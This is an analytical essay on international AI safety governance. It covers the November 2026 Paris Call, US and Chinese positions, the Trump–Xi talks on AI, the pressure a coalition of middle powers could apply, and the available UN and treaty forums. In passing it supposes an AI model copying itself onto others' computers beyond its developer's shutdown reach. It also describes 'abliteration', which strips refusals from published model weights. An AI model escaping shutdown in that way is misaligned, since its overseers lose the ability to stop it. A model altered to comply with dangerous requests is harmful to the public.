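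Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is quicker to agree, requires governments to give up less independence, and lets countries with different interests compromise. It also suits subjects that nobody yet understands well, because governments can correct a standard more easily than a treaty. This is especially important for AI. A treaty written in 2023 might have set limits by the amount of computing power used in training, and would have needed amending as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less.

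They expect states to want binding rules, and someone to apply them, rather than soft law when one side can gain a great deal by cheating. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds the same division in proposals for AI, where people who want firm limits on development mostly want a treaty, and others prefer codes and standards within existing institutions.

Soft law, which supporters often present as a first step towards something firmer, can also stay informal, as the G7's missile export rules have for almost 40 years. For testing AI models and screening DNA orders, waiting for a treaty would probably do more harm than good, since members can legislate now and compare results. But for limits on how far countries may develop AI, or on how many warheads they may keep, the years it takes to negotiate binding rules and inspections are hard to avoid, because no government is likely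 to hold back for long on the strength of a rival's communiqué.

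## Could an agreement work without the United States or China, or in another forum?

An agreement without the United States or China could improve the testing of AI models, spread warnings about accidents and pay for safety research. But it could not stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous model, and nearly all the strongest developers are based in those two countries. Nine governments signed a declaration without them in November 2026. The two countries have begun to talk and have agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, though they have published little about how it would work.

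### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the most advanced AI. They included heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political declaration that governments and companies could sign.

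The full text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). These are the main promises:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, so that people can compare them.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
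- Developers will have ways to shut down the models they run, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

The promise on shutdown matters most for existential risk, because it covers models that a company is still training or using only internally. But the developers promised only to be able to shut a model down, and did not say when they would do so. They also limited the promise to operations "within their control", so it would not cover a model that had copied itself onto someone else's computers.

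The signatories were less firm about incident reporting. They are committed to early warning systems in general, but they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. No signatory has to report a particular kind of incident by a deadline.

The nine governments on the Dutch list of 10 November are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are G7 members, and they are also the only four that belong to the G20 as individual countries. The list that Canada's Prime Minister published on the first day did not yet include Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom. The Dutch list also includes nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The declaration remains open to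 others.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta and China had not signed the call. The United States had not signed either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Macron wrote that day that he had obtained commitments from everyone on his three priorities, a broader claim than the list of signatures supports.

The governments' copies of the text also differ by one word. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits it. The difference has no legal effect because the declaration is not a treaty, but governments find verification the hardest part of any AI agreement to accept.

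### Does the Call have teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call is too weak. The signatories agreed on a common way to measure danger, but Stanciuc points out that they set no shared limit on how much danger should stop a release.

In this respect the Call is weaker than an earlier text that it cites. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own limit, which is a serious weakness, but outsiders could at least ask whether the company had kept to it.

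The declaration's section on accountability offers the best answer to CeSIA. In it, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A government could therefore enforce the commitment through its own law, as G7 members do with their missile export rules. But many governments have no such standards for frontier AI. Until they do, the commitment will be easy to meet, so CeSIA's criticism is fair.

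### The American objection and the Chinese offer

The Trump administration opposes international AI rules in general, not only at the G20. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026).

US domestic policy is similar. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. To join a treaty that made testing compulsory, the administration would therefore have to accept a requirement it has refused to impose domestically.

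The United States does sign international texts on AI when they promote growth or secure supplies. The State Department runs Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to protect supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

China presents itself as the defender of international cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, which would probably be based there. Just Security, an American law and policy site, attributes China's approach partly to its opposition to US export controls, and notes that China's global action plan for AI came from the Shanghai conference rather than directly from the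 government.

The new organisation has not yet shown that it would restrain anyone. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July observed that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. Chinese law covers misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the same broad categories as international safety reports. The experts disagreed about whether Chinese officials already take catastrophic risk seriously or would do so only after seeing evidence of human-level AI.

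President Xi has said that AI must develop under human control. That is more encouraging than Trump's dismissals, but China has less to lose by saying it, because its best models are some months behind the American ones and a rule that slowed the leading country would help China catch up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI was on the agenda each time. Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Officials held follow-up talks on AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those talks candid and constructive.

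Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

The American and Chinese announcements of the talks match closely, but they name the subject differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". In most writing on AI safety, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any person. The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about superhuman machines. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use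 the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council did not use it.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happens, American and Chinese testers may learn to trust each other's methods, and any later agreement would need that trust.

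The incident channel could be the most useful result. If a Chinese model began attacking American power stations, for example, Beijing could quickly tell Washington that nobody there had ordered the attack, which might prevent a war. But a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

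Whether such a line works depends on those details. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. An AI channel could fail in the same way unless technical staff on both sides use it for minor incidents first.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers more than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target a computer has chosen is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

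BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That would be a notable change from Trump's position in September, but the phrase means little until the two governments say what the guardrails are. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, listed the new limits among the threats to the improvement in relations.

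The two presidents had planned a fourth meeting for 2026, at an international summit in the United States. This must be the G20 in Miami, where other members will be able to ask them what they have agreed.

### How much pressure a coalition could apply

Britain hopes to start with the countries that are ready. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" that would unite rich countries around common technical standards. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also calls for Britain to lead cooperation among middle powers, countries with significant influence but less than the United States or China. The case for a coalition depends on what its members could offer or withhold.

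**Markets.** Japan, Britain, France and Canada are among the world's dozen largest economies. They could admit only models that had passed an agreed test, which would put much more pressure on developers if the whole European Union joined them. But a ban would hurt their own companies. The Brookings experts said that after Washington held up Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Countries with that fear are poorly placed to threaten to block the models themselves. The threat is more believable when the condition is easy to meet, such as a few weeks of testing.

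**Chips.** The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms make many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories need. The Dutch and Japanese governments both signed the Paris Call, so the coalition could in theory halt the chip industry, but it is very unlikely to try. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government has a say in where they are exported, and the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica. The coalition could also put little new pressure on China, because the two governments already restrict sales of this equipment to Chinese factories.

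**Data centres.** AI developers need a lot of electricity, and countries such as Norway have plenty of cheap hydropower. A host government could require a company to declare its large training runs and admit inspectors. The company could build elsewhere instead, so this would work only if most of the attractive host countries set the same conditions. Bahrain signed the Paris Call, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have much larger plans for data centres, are not listed as signatories.

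**Procurement.** Governments could buy AI only from companies that accept independent evaluation. Public contracts are valuable, and this condition would not require a new treaty or, in many countries, a new law. The United States is using its own purchases for a different purpose, with a presidential memorandum of 5 June that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If the two sets of demands conflicted, a company would probably follow those of the larger customer.

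The coalition's members could therefore impose modest conditions, especially on products sold to them. They would find it harder to demand anything a company or its home government strongly opposed, because the United States can retaliate. It won its companies an exemption from the minimum tax merely by threatening to retaliate.

### What it could not reach

A coalition inspector could not enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Paris Call even though their government has not, so they might let evaluators in voluntarily. But the US government could forbid them to share details of a model with foreigners. It has already shown that it can cut off foreign users within days, and officials now use a classified process to decide which models fall under the June executive order.

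A careful company in the coalition would also face competitors outside it. If Anthropic paused a model after a worrying test while Google and Meta carried on, Anthropic might lose its customers without reducing the danger much.

Another difficulty is that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The Paris signatories acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", in which someone alters a published model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A coalition could stop its own companies from selling such a model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

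Chatham House concluded in December that Britain needs both the United States and China. That is right for any limit on how far companies may develop AI, because an agreement that includes neither country would not reduce the danger if either could produce a dangerous model.

I think it would be a mistake to apply the same test to everything else. Some measures reduce the risk even when the two powers ignore them:

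- Safety research helps everyone who uses it. If a laboratory in Montreal found a reliable way to keep advanced AI under control, American and Chinese companies would have good reason to copy it.
- Members can regulate the developers they have, as Britain could with Google DeepMind even though Google did not sign the Paris Call.
- A whistleblower channel can extend beyond its host's borders. An employee in an American company's London office could warn British officials about a model in San Francisco, although American secrecy law might limit what the employee could hand over.
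- Members can prepare for other people's mistakes by repairing software faster, checking DNA orders and storing respirators.

Governments have discussed a joint laboratory for the first of these. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a Chatham House collection edited by Krasodomski (2024), includes an essay by Elliot Jones on a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Such a laboratory would need access to the strongest models to do the most useful research, so it would still depend on the cooperation of American companies, if not their government.

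### Other places to negotiate

Governments could also take the subject to the UN, continue the series of AI summits, leave it to Washington and Beijing, or write a new treaty. Each choice involves giving something up:

| Forum | Who takes part | Speed | Expertise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Agreed at one meeting | Strong, since leading developers signed | None |
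| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | First report in July 2026 | Strong, but no right to test models | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | All UN members | Slow, with one more meeting authorised | Mostly general | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Days, if the five agree | Little of its own | Can bind every UN member |
| AI summits | Changes with the host | About one a year | Strong at first | None |
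| US–China agreement | Two states | Fast, if both presidents want it | Authority over most leading developers | Whatever the two choose |
| New treaty | The states that ratify it | Usually years | Depends on whom negotiators invite | Binding on its members |

The UN's scientific panel may be more useful than its lack of power suggests. In the laboratory games described earlier, groups failed when they did not know how much restraint was enough. The panel, which has a three-year remit, comes closer than any other world body to having the job of reducing that uncertainty for AI. Its preliminary report found gaps in how companies measure and reduce risks before releasing a model.

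The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Some of the Brookings experts found the discussion abstract. Before the meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capabilities first, while almost every other group consulted put safety first. A forum is unlikely to set strict limits on AI when most of its members want more of it. One participant thought the UN could be most useful in coordinating existing institutions.

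**The Security Council.** The Security Council can order every UN member to act, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, as can Britain, France and Russia, so it could not bypass either country. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws against helping terrorists acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could use the same power to make states outlaw the theft of frontier models or the use of AI to design a virus. The Paris Call lists the Council's 23 September meeting on AI among the efforts it builds on, but a discussion there commits nobody.

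**The AI summits.** Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The 2024 Seoul summit produced the company commitments on risk limits. Later summits moved away from safety. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the appetite for significant regulation had faded by the 2025 meeting, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

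The summits' main legacy is probably the network of government testing institutes that formed around them. The Paris signatories want this network to make evaluations easier to compare. The network can continue even if the next host has no interest in loss of control.

The United States and China could make an agreement between themselves. Their own laws could restrain most of the world's leading developers, and two states can monitor and punish each other more easily than 20 can. The Brookings experts doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as what to do when someone misuses a published model.

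But a private deal might suit the two powers better than anyone else. They could agree on military hotlines and on keeping frontier models away from terrorists while continuing to race. Other countries would also have to trust them to comply, unless the two powers allowed outside inspectors.

A new treaty could bind willing countries immediately and let others join later. Canada and its partners did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. The ban still made the weapons less acceptable, and many countries destroyed their stocks. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland and several of Russia's other neighbours left the treaty because they wanted landmines for their defence.

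An AI treaty could have the same problem, because members are likely to leave when a dangerous rival stays outside. The landmine comparison also makes an AI treaty look more promising than it is. Every country that gave up landmines removed some of the danger to civilians, but most of the countries likely to join an AI treaty have no frontier developer to restrain.

There is some support for a new institution, at least. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. A joint statement hosted by the Dutch government asks UN members to explore an international institution, but EconoTimes notes that the statement is not a treaty and remains open for signature.

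Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. It therefore recommends preparing now, with diplomatic back-channels, networks of experts, and better sharing of information between companies and governments. This is good advice if people survive the first crisis. A coalition could also draft the rules in advance, so that the United States and China would have a tested text to sign when their opinions changed.

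### Who gets a say

Countries outside the small groups object that a few rich governments are making rules for a technology that affects everyone. China has used this resentment by presenting its new organisation as a partner for countries that want to build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. Several of the Brookings experts saw the UN Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South (the poorer countries mainly of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to influence the rules.

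Their complaint has a strong basis. A pandemic that someone designed with an American model would kill people in Kenya who had no say in the model's release. If a club gave only its own members access to the best defensive tools, hospitals elsewhere would be easier to attack. And countries sometimes face penalties under rules they had no part in writing, as Vietnam may with the money-laundering standards.

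Supporters reply that small groups act sooner. The Paris Call took one meeting, while the UN's Dialogue has produced no rules and is authorized to meet only once more. The G7 started both the missile regime and the money-laundering task force with a handful of countries, and other governments joined later. AI may advance too quickly for a slower process. The supporters are right that speed matters, because a vote on the rules is of little use to a country if a dangerous model is built before the rules are in place.

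Once the first draft exists, speed is a weaker reason to keep other countries out. An excluded government has no reason to enforce the rules, and a developer could move its data centres to that country to avoid them. Sierra Leone's signature on the Paris Call is a start, but the signatories would need many more like it. They could offer early warnings of incidents, help with testing and quick access to software repairs to any country that adopts their standards. They could also let those countries help decide what counts as an incident, because a failure that looks minor in London might shut down the only payment system in Freetown.
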